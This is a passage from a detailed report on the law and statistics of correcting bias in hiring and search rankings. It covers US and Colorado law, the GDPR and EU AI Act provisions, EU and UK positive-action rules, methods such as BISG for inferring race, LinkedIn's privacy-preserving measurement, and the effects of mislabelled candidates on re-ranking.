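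None of this repeals disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991 and only Congress or the courts can remove. Rejected applicants can still file a complaint with the EEOC, wait for a right-to-sue notice, and then sue on their own. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide group action to proceed under a separate age-discrimination law, based on a claim that Workday's hiring software disadvantages applicants over 40. Private plaintiffs can also challenge corrections as disparate treatment, and the EEOC is now much more likely to support those claims.

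Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. An employer there might therefore have to fix a ranker's disparate impact under state law without using a correction that counts as disparate treatment under federal law.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended effects, in areas such as hiring and lending. The Act exempted systems used only to test for discrimination or to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A re-ranker might not have qualified, since it reorders a pool without adding anyone. A state exemption also could not have protected an employer from a claim under Title VII.

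Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the Act. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the Act violated equal protection because its requirement to prevent unintended disparities pushed companies to treat people differently by race and sex, and its exemption for efforts to increase diversity allowed them to discriminate. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026), the federal government had never before joined a lawsuit against a state AI law.

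The first argument applies well beyond Colorado, because every disparate-impact law gives employers a reason to think about race. It is weaker against a law that a company can satisfy by repairing its data, as Kim recommends, than against one that requires proportional results. The second argument is closer to *SFFA*, at least where a company uses race to choose between individuals.

A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI Act on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 Act never took effect. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

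The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops both the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption. It focuses on telling people when software has affected an important decision about them. The bill covers rankings that influence hiring but excludes "search", which it does not define. An employer that ranks its own applicants and interviews the top five is probably covered, but a recruiter searching a professional network might not be, unless the attorney general's rules or a court clarify the point.

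Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, a rule that expires in 2030. People who think a ranker discriminated against them can still sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination law, and following the disclosure rules is not a defence. Courts will divide responsibility between the company that built the software and the one that used it, by their share of the fault.

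The disclosure rules could make such lawsuits easier to bring. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, an employer must explain what role the software played and how to request the categories and sources of personal data it used. A woman who suspects that a ranker underrates women could learn that it used employment gaps, and the man who dropped from fourth place to sixth could learn that it used his sex. Rejected candidates have rarely been able to get such information before suing.

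## European and British law on sensitive data and positive action

American employers may usually ask applicants for their race and sex, and the legal risk comes mainly from acting on the answers. In Europe and Britain, an employer or platform must determine both whether it may process the group label and whether it may let the label change someone's position. Different bodies of law govern these two steps, and permission for one doesn't imply permission for the other.

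The Dutch dating app Breeze recommended people partly on the basis of likes from similar users, which risked disadvantaging some ethnic groups. In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But according to van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, no legal exception let the company process the data it needed to do so.

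### Which labels count as sensitive

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), bans the processing of special categories of data unless an exception applies. Article 9 lists these categories as ethnic or racial origin, political opinions, religion or belief, union membership, health, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, sex life and sexual orientation.

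EU discrimination directives protect six characteristics, but van Bekkum notes that Article 9 of the GDPR covers only four of them: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. It does not cover sex or age. LinkedIn's 2018 re-ranker used inferred gender, so it would not need an Article 9 exception, only an ordinary legal basis such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The company would still have to tell people about the processing, collect no more data than it needs and, if it relied on legitimate interest, let people object.

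In 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that Article 9's ban also covers data that reveal a special category indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. A platform that infers ethnic origin from surnames is therefore probably processing sensitive data. The same court held in 2017 that no single criterion can determine a person's ethnic origin, which casts doubt on labels based only on surnames.

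Two exceptions matter most for correcting rankings. The first is explicit consent, which is often invalid where one side has much more power, as when a job applicant fears being rejected for refusing. The second covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but an EU or national law must provide for it. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in the EU that did so for correcting bias in AI systems. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 partly filled this gap, and in July 2026 Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a.

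### The six conditions in Article 4a

Article 4a distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Its first paragraph applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include software for recruiting and selecting staff. They may exceptionally process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets six conditions, which apply on top of the GDPR:

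1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
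5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it strictly needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

Van Bekkum illustrates the first condition with a student grants office that looks for fraud using each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. To find out whether these features are proxies for ethnic origin, the office needs to know the students' ethnic origin. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably not be good enough, because they describe everyone in an area, not just the students who received grants.

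In the Court of Justice's case law, "strictly necessary" means choosing the least intrusive measure that works and defining its purpose precisely. Van Bekkum concludes that providers must specify which bias they are looking for, and that testing a sample is preferable to testing everyone. This favours using sensitive data to measure disparities over using it in the ranking itself, because measurement can rely on a sample while re-ranking requires a label for every candidate. If a group holds 30% of the top places, labels for 1,000 randomly chosen people in those places would usually give an estimate of that share within about 3 percentage points.

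### Other systems and deployers

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. All six conditions still apply. Lawmakers gave the example of tools that score applications for permits or licences, which can shut some groups out of public services. A social media feed or a dating app can also qualify, so a company in Breeze's position would now have a basis for detecting bias.

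This paragraph creates no duty to look for bias, so a company that never checks its feed for ethnic disparities does not breach Article 4a, though it may still be liable under discrimination law. A company that does check needs a second legal basis, because the GDPR requires one for all personal data. For providers of high-risk systems, van Bekkum thinks the most plausible basis is their legal obligation to examine their data for bias. Other companies have no such obligation under the AI Act, so many would have to rely on legitimate interest. People can then object, and if many do, the remaining sample may no longer be representative.

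### Applying Article 4a to a live ranking

The deletion condition suits a one-off repair better than a ranker that keeps changing. Suppose a platform finds that its ranker underrates candidates from an ethnic minority, and closes the gap in March by fixing the training data. It must then delete the labels. If retraining in June reopens the gap, the platform can't detect this without collecting labels again. It could keep anonymous totals from March for comparison and ask a new sample of candidates for their ethnicity at each check.

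It is uncertain whether the text permits regular checks of this kind. Van Bekkum argued that the old provision allowed providers to look for bias only in the data they used to train, validate and test a system, and that lawmakers had deliberately ruled out continuous monitoring of systems in use. That limit still seems to apply to providers of high-risk systems, since their permission still refers to the AI Act's rules on those datasets. The second paragraph of the new provision has no such reference and also covers deployers. Because deployers only deal with systems in use, the permission would be of little use to them if it excluded checks on live systems.

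If this reading is right, an employer may check a hiring ranker's live results for ethnic bias, but the company that built the ranker may not. An employer often has too little data to detect bias. If 6 of its 40 applicants belong to a minority and it chooses five to interview at random, it will choose none of the six 42% of the time. The provider could combine results from hundreds of employers, but the ban on sharing stops employers from sending it their applicants' ethnicity labels. Employers could send counts instead, though a count of one or two people may reveal who those people are.

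The ban on sharing also limits outside audits. Behzad and colleagues measured LinkedIn's recruiter search from outside, but an independent auditor could not obtain ethnicity labels that the company had collected under Article 4a. The company could run the auditor's tests itself and share only the totals, though the auditor would then have to trust the company's labels and code. It is unclear whether a contractor working on the company's instructions is an "other party" under Article 4a. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes such contractors, but Article 4a does not use that term.

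For rankings, the most important uncertainty is what counts as "correction". The permission clearly covers using labels to repair training data, but it is more doubtful whether it covers using a candidate's label each time a list is re-ranked. One argument that it does is that re-ranking corrects a biased result, and the second paragraph does not restrict corrections to a particular stage. The argument against is that the permission is exceptional, and the deletion condition implies that a correction is finished at some point, whereas DetGreedy has to keep running because the disparity returns as soon as it stops. A cautious platform would use sensitive labels to measure disparities and build better models, and keep them out of the ranking itself. According to an article on Mondaq, in January 2026 EU data protection authorities and the Commission were planning joint guidelines on how the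 AI Act and the GDPR interact, which could settle the point.

Article 22 of the GDPR could also apply to using these labels at ranking time. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, ranking candidates could be one if a recruiter simply interviews whoever comes top. Article 22 bars such decisions from using special categories of data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 4a might be such a law, but only if "correction" covers ranking-time use.

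### The proposal to amend the GDPR

A separate proposal would change the GDPR itself, but it would do little to help correct bias. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Under their text, special categories of data could remain in AI training data only if they were included incidentally. Developers who found such data would have to delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Measuring an ethnic disparity requires collecting such data deliberately, so platforms would still depend on Article 4a or consent.

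The text may also change. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts a position. Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

### Four European cases on positive action

Even if a platform may lawfully process its protected-group labels, moving a woman above a man because of her sex is direct discrimination under EU law unless it counts as positive action, a measure that helps an under-represented or disadvantaged group. The EU treaties let member states permit such measures for the under-represented sex in working life, but don't require them to. A company therefore needs a national law that permits its scheme, and the scheme must stay within limits that the Court of Justice set in four cases, all concerning sex and public employers.

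In *Kalanke* (1995), the city of Bremen considered Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann equally qualified for a post as section manager in its parks department. Its law gave the job to the woman in such a case if women held fewer than half the posts at that level. The Court held that EU law did not allow "absolute and unconditional priority" of this kind, because it imposed an equal result instead of promoting equal opportunity.

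Two years later, *Marschall* concerned a similar rule for teachers in North Rhine-Westphalia, but with an exception where reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The Court accepted the rule on condition that the employer assessed every candidate objectively and individually, and that those reasons could override the preference. It also explained that a preference between equally qualified people can be fair because a woman and a man with equal qualifications do not necessarily have equal chances. Employers may assume, for instance, that women will interrupt their careers more often.

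In *Badeck* (March 2000), the Court reviewed several rules from the German state of Hesse, two of which resemble ranking corrections. One set a minimum share of women for temporary academic posts, at least equal to women's share of graduates in each discipline. The Court accepted this target because it reflected how many people had the training. The other required employers, where women were under-represented, to interview at least as many women as men, or every woman who met the requirements for the job. The Court accepted this too, because an interview gives a qualified woman an extra opportunity but does not guarantee her the job.

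*Abrahamsson* (July 2000) set the outer limit on preferences for the under-represented sex. A Swedish regulation required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of that sex over a better-qualified one, unless the difference in merit was so large that the appointment would not be objective. The University of Gothenburg used it to appoint Elisabet Fogelqvist as a professor, although the selection board had ranked Leif Anderson above her. The Court rejected the regulation because the choice ultimately depended on sex alone. But it accepted a preference between candidates whose merits are equal or "substantially equivalent", if the employer also considers each candidate's personal situation.

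### What the cases imply for a re-ranker

In the earlier list of six men and four women, with interviews for the top five, DetGreedy gives the last interview to the woman who scores .87 instead of the man who scores .90. If the list determined who got the job, this would be hard to defend, because DetGreedy does not check whether candidates are equally qualified. Under *Abrahamsson*, the employer would have to show that .87 and .90 are substantially equivalent, which is plausible if the scores are too imprecise to distinguish them. A gap of .20 would be much harder to defend, but neither DetGreedy nor FA\*IR accounts for the size of the gap.

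Evidence of bias would strengthen the employer's case. If an audit showed that the ranker takes .035 off women's scores on average, the woman's corrected score would be .905, so the employer could argue that she is at least as qualified as the man. But the .035 is only an average, and the Court's cases require an individual assessment.

That requirement is the main difficulty for any automatic system. DetGreedy uses only each candidate's score and sex, so it can't account for a reason to favour the man, such as a long period of unemployment. An employer with one vacancy could have the program flag the swap and a person compare the two profiles, but a platform that handles thousands of searches could not do this for each list.

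A platform's best argument rests on *Badeck*. A place in search results is even further from a job than an interview is, since the recruiter still has to open the profile, contact the person and choose. The argument is weaker if recruiters rarely look beyond the first few names, because anyone moved below those names loses the opportunity altogether. *Badeck* also supports a target based on the qualified pool, such as LinkedIn's, more clearly than one based on the general population.

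The correction should also work in one direction only. The treaty exception protects the under-represented sex, but DetGreedy's ceilings can push women down the ranking even in an occupation where men already hold most of the jobs, which positive action can't justify. FA\*IR fits the case law better because it sets only a minimum for the protected group.

Lawmakers have since written the same limits into a 2022 directive on company boards. When listed companies covered by its targets choose between equally qualified candidates for a directorship, they must prefer the one from the under-represented sex, unless an objective assessment of the other candidate's situation overrides the preference.

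### British rules on positive action

In England, Wales and Scotland, two sections of the Equality Act 2010 govern positive action. Section 158 covers general measures. An employer who reasonably thinks that a group is disadvantaged or under-represented may take proportionate steps to help its members, such as training or advertising aimed at them. Section 159 covers recruitment and promotion, where an employer may favour one person over another because of a protected characteristic only if all of these are true:

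- The employer reasonably thinks that people with the characteristic are disadvantaged or under-represented.
- The person favoured is as qualified as the other.
- The employer has no policy of treating people with the characteristic more favourably in recruitment or promotion.
- The preference is a proportionate way to reduce the disadvantage or increase participation.

The ban on policies is a serious obstacle for a re-ranker, because a program that applies a preference to every list is a policy. Such a program would probably be unlawful even if it only broke exact ties. The man who scores .90 could also easily argue, using the employer's own scores, that the woman who scores .87 is not as qualified.

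An employer cannot easily avoid this by treating everyone above a pass mark as equal. Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who passed its interview as equal, then gave priority to those with certain protected characteristics. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force rejected, sued. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force could not reasonably have thought all 127 were equally qualified, and so had discriminated against him. Tribunal decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning applies to any ranker that groups its scores into wide bands.

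A platform that only reorders search results might argue that the more flexible section 158 applies because the recruiter has not yet begun deciding whom to hire. This argument is more plausible for a general search of a professional network than for a list of applicants for a particular job.

The Equality Act has a different rule for disability. Treating a disabled person more favourably than a non-disabled person because of the disability is not discrimination against the non-disabled person. Employers can therefore guarantee interviews to disabled applicants who meet the minimum requirements, and a re-ranker could in principle move them up the ranking without relying on either section.

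### British rules on equality monitoring

Britain kept the GDPR's ban on processing special categories of data after leaving the EU, but the Data Protection Act 2018 makes an exception for monitoring equality. The exception covers data on racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may process these data when necessary to identify or keep under review whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, so that it can promote equality. It must normally have a written policy on how it protects and deletes the data, and it may not use the exception if the processing is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. People can also require the organisation, in writing, to stop processing their data.

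This exception suits a live ranking better than Article 4a because it permits keeping equality under review, so a platform could check its results after every retraining without first deciding that the bias has been corrected. But it does not cover processing for measures or decisions about a particular person. A British employer may therefore use ethnicity labels to check whether its ranker places Black applicants too low, but may not rely on this exception to move an individual Black applicant up. To do that, it would need another legal basis, such as explicit consent, and would still have to comply with section 159.

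## How group data is collected, inferred and protected

A platform that is legally allowed to use group labels still has to obtain them by asking people, inferring them from names, addresses or photographs, or looking them up in another organisation's records.

| Source | Accuracy | Coverage | Consent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Best, because people describe themselves | Often low | Yes, if answering is optional | Those who answer differ from those who don't |
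| First name, for sex | About 95% | Nearly everyone | Usually none | More errors for Black and Asian names |
| Surname and address, for race | Varies widely by group | Most people in the United States | Usually none | Black people in mostly white areas count as white |
| Photograph, for race | Similar to the best name-based methods | People who post a picture | Usually none | Sorting people by their faces |
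| Linked records | Over 90% in one large test | People in both sets of records | Given for another purpose | Exposing other private details |

### Asking people

About 6% of LinkedIn's United States members have answered its voluntary survey on race or ethnicity, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024). That is still a large number of people, but the sample is self-selected, which can distort the results.

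Suppose half of a platform's Black members and half of its white members hold senior jobs. Recruiters contact 20% of senior members of either race, 10% of junior white members and 5% of junior Black members. Overall, they contact 15% of white members and 12.5% of Black members, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. Suppose also that 9% of senior members and 3% of junior members answer the survey. The response rate is 6% for both races, but three quarters of the respondents are senior. Among respondents, the contact rates are 17.5% for white members and 16.25% for Black members, so the measured gap is 1.25 points, half the true one. Collecting more responses would not correct this if senior members were still three times as likely to respond.

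The platform could correct this by giving junior respondents more weight, because it knows who is senior, but it can't correct for a difference it has no record of. *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who know their race is treated unfairly are more reluctant to disclose it. If so, the people a ranker treats worst may be the most likely to be missing from the group data.

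LinkedIn tried reweighting its survey, but *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted results showed the right direction of bias but not its size reliably, and that each AI system would have needed its own adjustment. The company's figures suggest how much the choice of sample could matter. Among survey respondents, 34.6% of white members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles, compared with 23.3% and 21.9% under a method that also covers people who did not answer. Badrinarayanan and colleagues warn that the two samples are not directly comparable, so the difference may not all come from who answered.

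### Looking people up in other records

A few American states record race in their public voter files. Outside auditors of online advertising often rely on these files, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025). Audits that rely on them leave out most states and everyone who isn't registered to vote.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2021) compared ethnicity in English hospital, school and talking-therapy records with the 2011 Census. Ethnicity matched in 90.7% to 93.3% of linked records, but the rate varied substantially between ethnic groups. Of the people with a stated ethnicity, 9.9% had more than one recorded.

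Someone who tells a hospital their ethnicity has not agreed to tell an employer. If a person declined to answer on the latest occasion, ONS recorded a refusal instead of using an earlier answer. This affected 5.0% of the population it covered. A less careful organisation could now easily ignore such wishes. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) describes software that can search a million records for 1,000 people in about ten minutes on one graphics processor, without training examples.

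### Guessing from names and photographs

First names usually indicate sex. To audit LinkedIn's recruiter search, Behzad and colleagues looked up candidates' names in United States Social Security data, which show how many men and women have had each name. They used commercial services for names not listed there. Only 2.3% of candidates remained unlabelled. The labels matched the researchers' judgement for 95% of 5,700 profiles, but the researchers judged from names and pictures, without asking the candidates.

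*Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) compares gender inferred from first names with the gender that public transport passengers in Washington reported. The inferred gender was right for 94% of passengers overall, but accuracy averaged 87% for Black and Asian names. Keeping only the most confident guesses would have raised accuracy but disproportionately excluded women and riders of colour.

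Inferring race accurately doesn't always require photographs. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared methods on 1,000 local elected officials in the United States. A language model given only the name and city was right for 90.4% of them, while a method that used names and photographs was right for 88.8%. Photographs can still be useful when perceived race matters. A host who discriminates does so by the race a guest seems to be, and Airbnb has people label the race they perceive in users' names and photographs.

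Language models infer race well partly because they use first names. On a Florida sample with equal numbers from four groups, the best model identified 81.7% of Black voters, while the standard method, which uses surname and location, identified 48.8%. The advantage is smaller when the standard method also uses first names. In Dasanaike's later paper, the language models' best overall accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 78.0% for the standard method with first names.

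These models also work in countries such as France, which prohibits the collection of racial and ethnic data. This helps researchers, but it also lets anyone with a list of names easily sort people by ethnicity. Some groups are much more exposed than others. In Lebanon, the best model identified the religious sect of 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics.

### How BISG works

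The standard method for estimating race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each common surname, the Census Bureau publishes the share of people who belong to each racial or ethnic group. BISG treats these shares as prior probabilities and updates them using the person's neighbourhood:

probability of a group = (group's share of the surname × share of the group living in the area) / (the same product, added up over all groups)

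In a hypothetical example, 60% of people with a certain surname are white, 35% are Black and 5% are from other groups. One of them lives in an area with 8,000 white, 10,000 Black and 1,800 other residents. The country has 200 million white people, 40 million Black people and 90 million others.

| Group | Share of surname | Share of group living in the area | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
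| White | .60 | 4 per 100,000 | 2.40 | 21% |
| Black | .35 | 25 per 100,000 | 8.75 | 78% |
| Other | .05 | 2 per 100,000 | .10 | 1% |

Knowing the neighbourhood raises the probability that this person is Black from 35% to 78%. The increase is large because about half the residents are Black, compared with about an eighth of the country's population. If the same person lived in an area with 18,000 white, 600 Black and 1,800 other residents, the probability would be 9%.

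The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each group. Greengard and Gelman doubt this in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), because people tend to live near their relatives. For example, the surname Kim is more common among Asian Americans in Los Angeles's Koreatown than among Asian Americans elsewhere.

### Probabilities and single labels

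A platform could label the person in the example Black, but *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* notes that BISG's designers did not intend it for labelling individual records. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, tested such labelling on Florida's voters. Assigning each voter their most likely group overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

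Assigning each person a single label also makes disparities look smaller. If 30% of the people labelled Black and 10% of those labelled white are from the other group, a real gap of 10 points appears as 6, because each group's average includes people from the other. Imana and colleagues show that audits of advertising can miss bias for this reason. They correct for it by using error rates measured in places where people's race is known.

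When group membership is estimated as probabilities, each person counts partly towards every group. The person in the example counts as .78 of a person in the Black average and .21 in the white average. This works well for counting people, but it can fail when comparing how they are treated. Suppose 100 people share a surname and an area, half of them Black and half white, and recruiters contact 10% of the Black people and 20% of the white people. BISG gives all 100 the same probabilities, so the weighted contact rate is 15% for both groups, which hides the 10-point gap.

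Chasalow and colleagues favour a different estimator, which assumes that a person's name makes no difference to the outcome once race and location are known. That assumption may be reasonable for voter turnout, but it is harder to accept in hiring, where recruiters see names and may react to them.

### Where BISG performs worst

In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) used a version of BISG to predict voters' race from surname, neighbourhood and party registration. They compared the most likely group for each voter with the race that voters in two states had reported.

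| Self-reported group | Florida voters put in the wrong group | North Carolina voters put in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% |
| Other | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so BISG relies heavily on the neighbourhood to tell them apart and is most often wrong about people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours. In the wealthiest areas it misclassified nearly all Black voters. Minority women are also harder to classify, probably because many change their surname when they marry. The Census Bureau publishes figures only for surnames shared by at least 100 people, so for people with rarer surnames BISG relies on the neighbourhood alone.

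Inferred and administrative labels are generally less accurate for small groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native were mislabeled in existing datasets.

Some measures of accuracy do not capture these failures. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* cites concordance scores for BISG of .93 to .95 for the four largest groups. A score of .93 for Black people means that a random Black person gets a higher probability of being Black than a random person from another group 93% of the time. BISG can achieve this score and still miss a third of Black people, if it gives them a higher probability of being white than of being Black.

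The pattern of errors matters for hiring because people in well-paid jobs are more likely to live in wealthy areas. An audit using BISG labels would probably undercount Black candidates most in searches for senior staff.

### How LinkedIn measures disparities by race

LinkedIn combines BISG with its survey in a method that Badrinarayanan and colleagues call Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation. Two teams take part. The testing team holds the race data, and the product team holds the results of the ranker under test. Neither should learn both a member's identity and that member's race data and results. As now deployed, the method works like this:

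1. The testing team randomly changes some survey answers. It keeps each answer with a probability of 94.7% and otherwise replaces it with one of the five other categories.
2. The team calculates BISG probabilities from surnames and postal areas and combines them with the altered answers. If any probability is above .825, it lowers it by a random amount and spreads the difference over the other groups. Without this step, a probability of 1 would reveal who had answered the survey.
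3. The team encrypts each member's ID and probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
4. The product team encrypts the IDs again with its own key, shuffles the rows and sends them back. It also sends its own table of encrypted IDs and encrypted test results.
5. The testing team adds its own encryption to the IDs in the product team's table. The order of encryption does not matter, just as (3²)⁵ equals (3⁵)². Each member now has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables, so the team can match the rows and then delete the IDs.
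6. The testing team decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to calculate weighted totals for each group. A technique called additive homomorphic encryption lets it add up the product team's results, and multiply them by the probabilities, without decrypting them.
7. The product team decrypts only the totals and works out each group's average. The teams delete the member-level data and the keys.

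Steps 3 to 7 are a form of secure two-party computation, in which two parties calculate something from their combined data without showing each other their own data. Step 1 provides differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the data. The parameter ε sets this limit, so that no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another.

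LinkedIn sets ε at 4.5, which allows a factor of about 90. That is weak protection by itself. If a tenth of respondents are Black, someone who saw an altered record marked "Black" could be 91% confident that the label was true. Osoba and colleagues accept that 4.5 is high for a guarantee used alone, and rely mainly on encryption and deletion.

The method adds no noise to the final averages, so someone could run a test twice, with and without one member, and learn about that person from the difference. LinkedIn relies on rules to prevent this, including a minimum number of records and approval before each new measurement. Both teams also belong to the same company, so members must trust them to keep their keys separate. Meta's systems, by contrast, involve outside organisations. *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes Meta's voluntary survey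 of Instagram users' race, which used a similar kind of secure computation.

### What the method permits

LinkedIn can use the method to check whether a ranker treats groups differently, for example by placing Black candidates below equally relevant white ones. The method is designed so that LinkedIn cannot use the estimates to re-rank anyone. A member's race estimate is never stored and never affects how LinkedIn's systems treat that member, unlike the gender labels that DetGreedy used.

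Osoba and colleagues report that tests of two AI systems found no statistically significant racial bias, which is mildly reassuring at best. BISG tends to shrink measured gaps when it can't tell groups apart, and LinkedIn's test finds a problem only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, which would miss some real differences. The test of how a system ranks members also combined Black, Hispanic and Native American people into one group, so a ranker that favoured Hispanic members and disadvantaged Black members could have passed.

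### Objections to inferring identity

Inferring someone's group assigns them an identity they did not choose. A LinkedIn member who skipped the survey to keep their race private may still get a BISG estimate, unless they also opt out in their privacy settings. LinkedIn reduces this harm by calculating a probability for each of several groups instead of choosing one, and by deleting the probabilities after use. It also rejected a plan to store the randomly altered survey answers, because the table would have linked some members to a false race. These steps keep LinkedIn from storing a wrong label for someone, but they do not mean that the person consented to the estimate.

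The categories also leave people out. LinkedIn uses six federal categories, none of which is for people of Middle Eastern descent. The government added one in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. The categories work poorly for people with several backgrounds too. *Differences in COVID-19 Hospitalizations by Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity in a Hospital* reports that 44% of 847 patients surveyed in Honolulu listed more than one race or ethnicity, averaging 3.1 each. Hawaii's population is unusually mixed, but the same problem exists elsewhere on a smaller scale.

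Labels for sex are usually even cruder. Behzad and colleagues used only "male" and "female", and acknowledge that this does not cover everyone. Such an audit either counts non-binary candidates as men or women or leaves them out, which is disrespectful and makes it unable to detect a ranker that treats them badly.

Failing to collect group data also does harm, mostly to minorities. Poor ethnicity records in Scotland's health service hid a 68% higher risk of COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers, according to a study cited in *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*. A hiring platform with no group data could similarly miss a disparity. A platform that infers group membership could too, because if it misclassifies a small group, it may conclude that the group has no problem.

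A voluntary survey that lets people choose several groups, or describe themselves in their own words, would meet most of the objections about identity, but it would miss everyone who does not answer. Temporary estimates can help account for these people when the aim is only to measure a disparity.

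## What wrong group labels do to a corrected ranking

A platform that only measures a disparity can account for errors in inferred labels, as *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris, 2025) does for rankings with several groups. Errors matter more when the platform uses the labels to rank people, because each label then helps decide one person's place.

### One wrong label in the example list

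Suppose a platform infers sex from first names and mislabels the woman who scores .89 as a man. The target for women stays at 40%, perhaps because it comes from published statistics. DetGreedy now has seven people labeled as men and three labeled as women to rank.

| Candidate | Rank by score | Rank after DetGreedy, correct labels | Rank after DetGreedy, .89 woman labelled a man |
|---|---|---|---|
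| Man, .95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Man, .93 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Man, .91 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Man, .90 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| **Woman, .89** | **5** | **3** | **7** |
| Man, .88 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Woman, .87 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Woman, .86 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Man, .80 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Woman, .79 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The correction gives third and fifth place to the women who score .87 and .86. The woman who scores .89 is mislabeled as a man, so she is ranked among the men and comes seventh. Without the correction she would have come fifth. A measure meant to help women therefore reduces the highest-scoring woman's exposure by 14%.

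This doesn't show up in the totals. The top five contain two women, so women's Skew@5 is zero even when calculated from everyone's true sex. Women's average exposure is .384, slightly higher than the .373 they get with correct labels, because DetGreedy moves the woman who scores .79 up to eighth to fill another place. An auditor would have to compare individual ranks before and after the correction to find the problem.

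The opposite mistake distorts the totals more. If the software mislabels the man who scores .88 as a woman, he gets fifth place. The woman who scores .87 should have had it, but she stays seventh, as she was before the correction. The platform's figures then show two women in the top five when there is only one.

Wrong labels can also change the target itself. LinkedIn's 2018 re-ranker set its target from the inferred gender of the people who matched the search. With a target set this way, labelling the .89 woman in the example a man would lower the target from 40% to 30%, and DetGreedy would put only one woman in the top five, the same number as before the correction.

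### Tests with real inference tools

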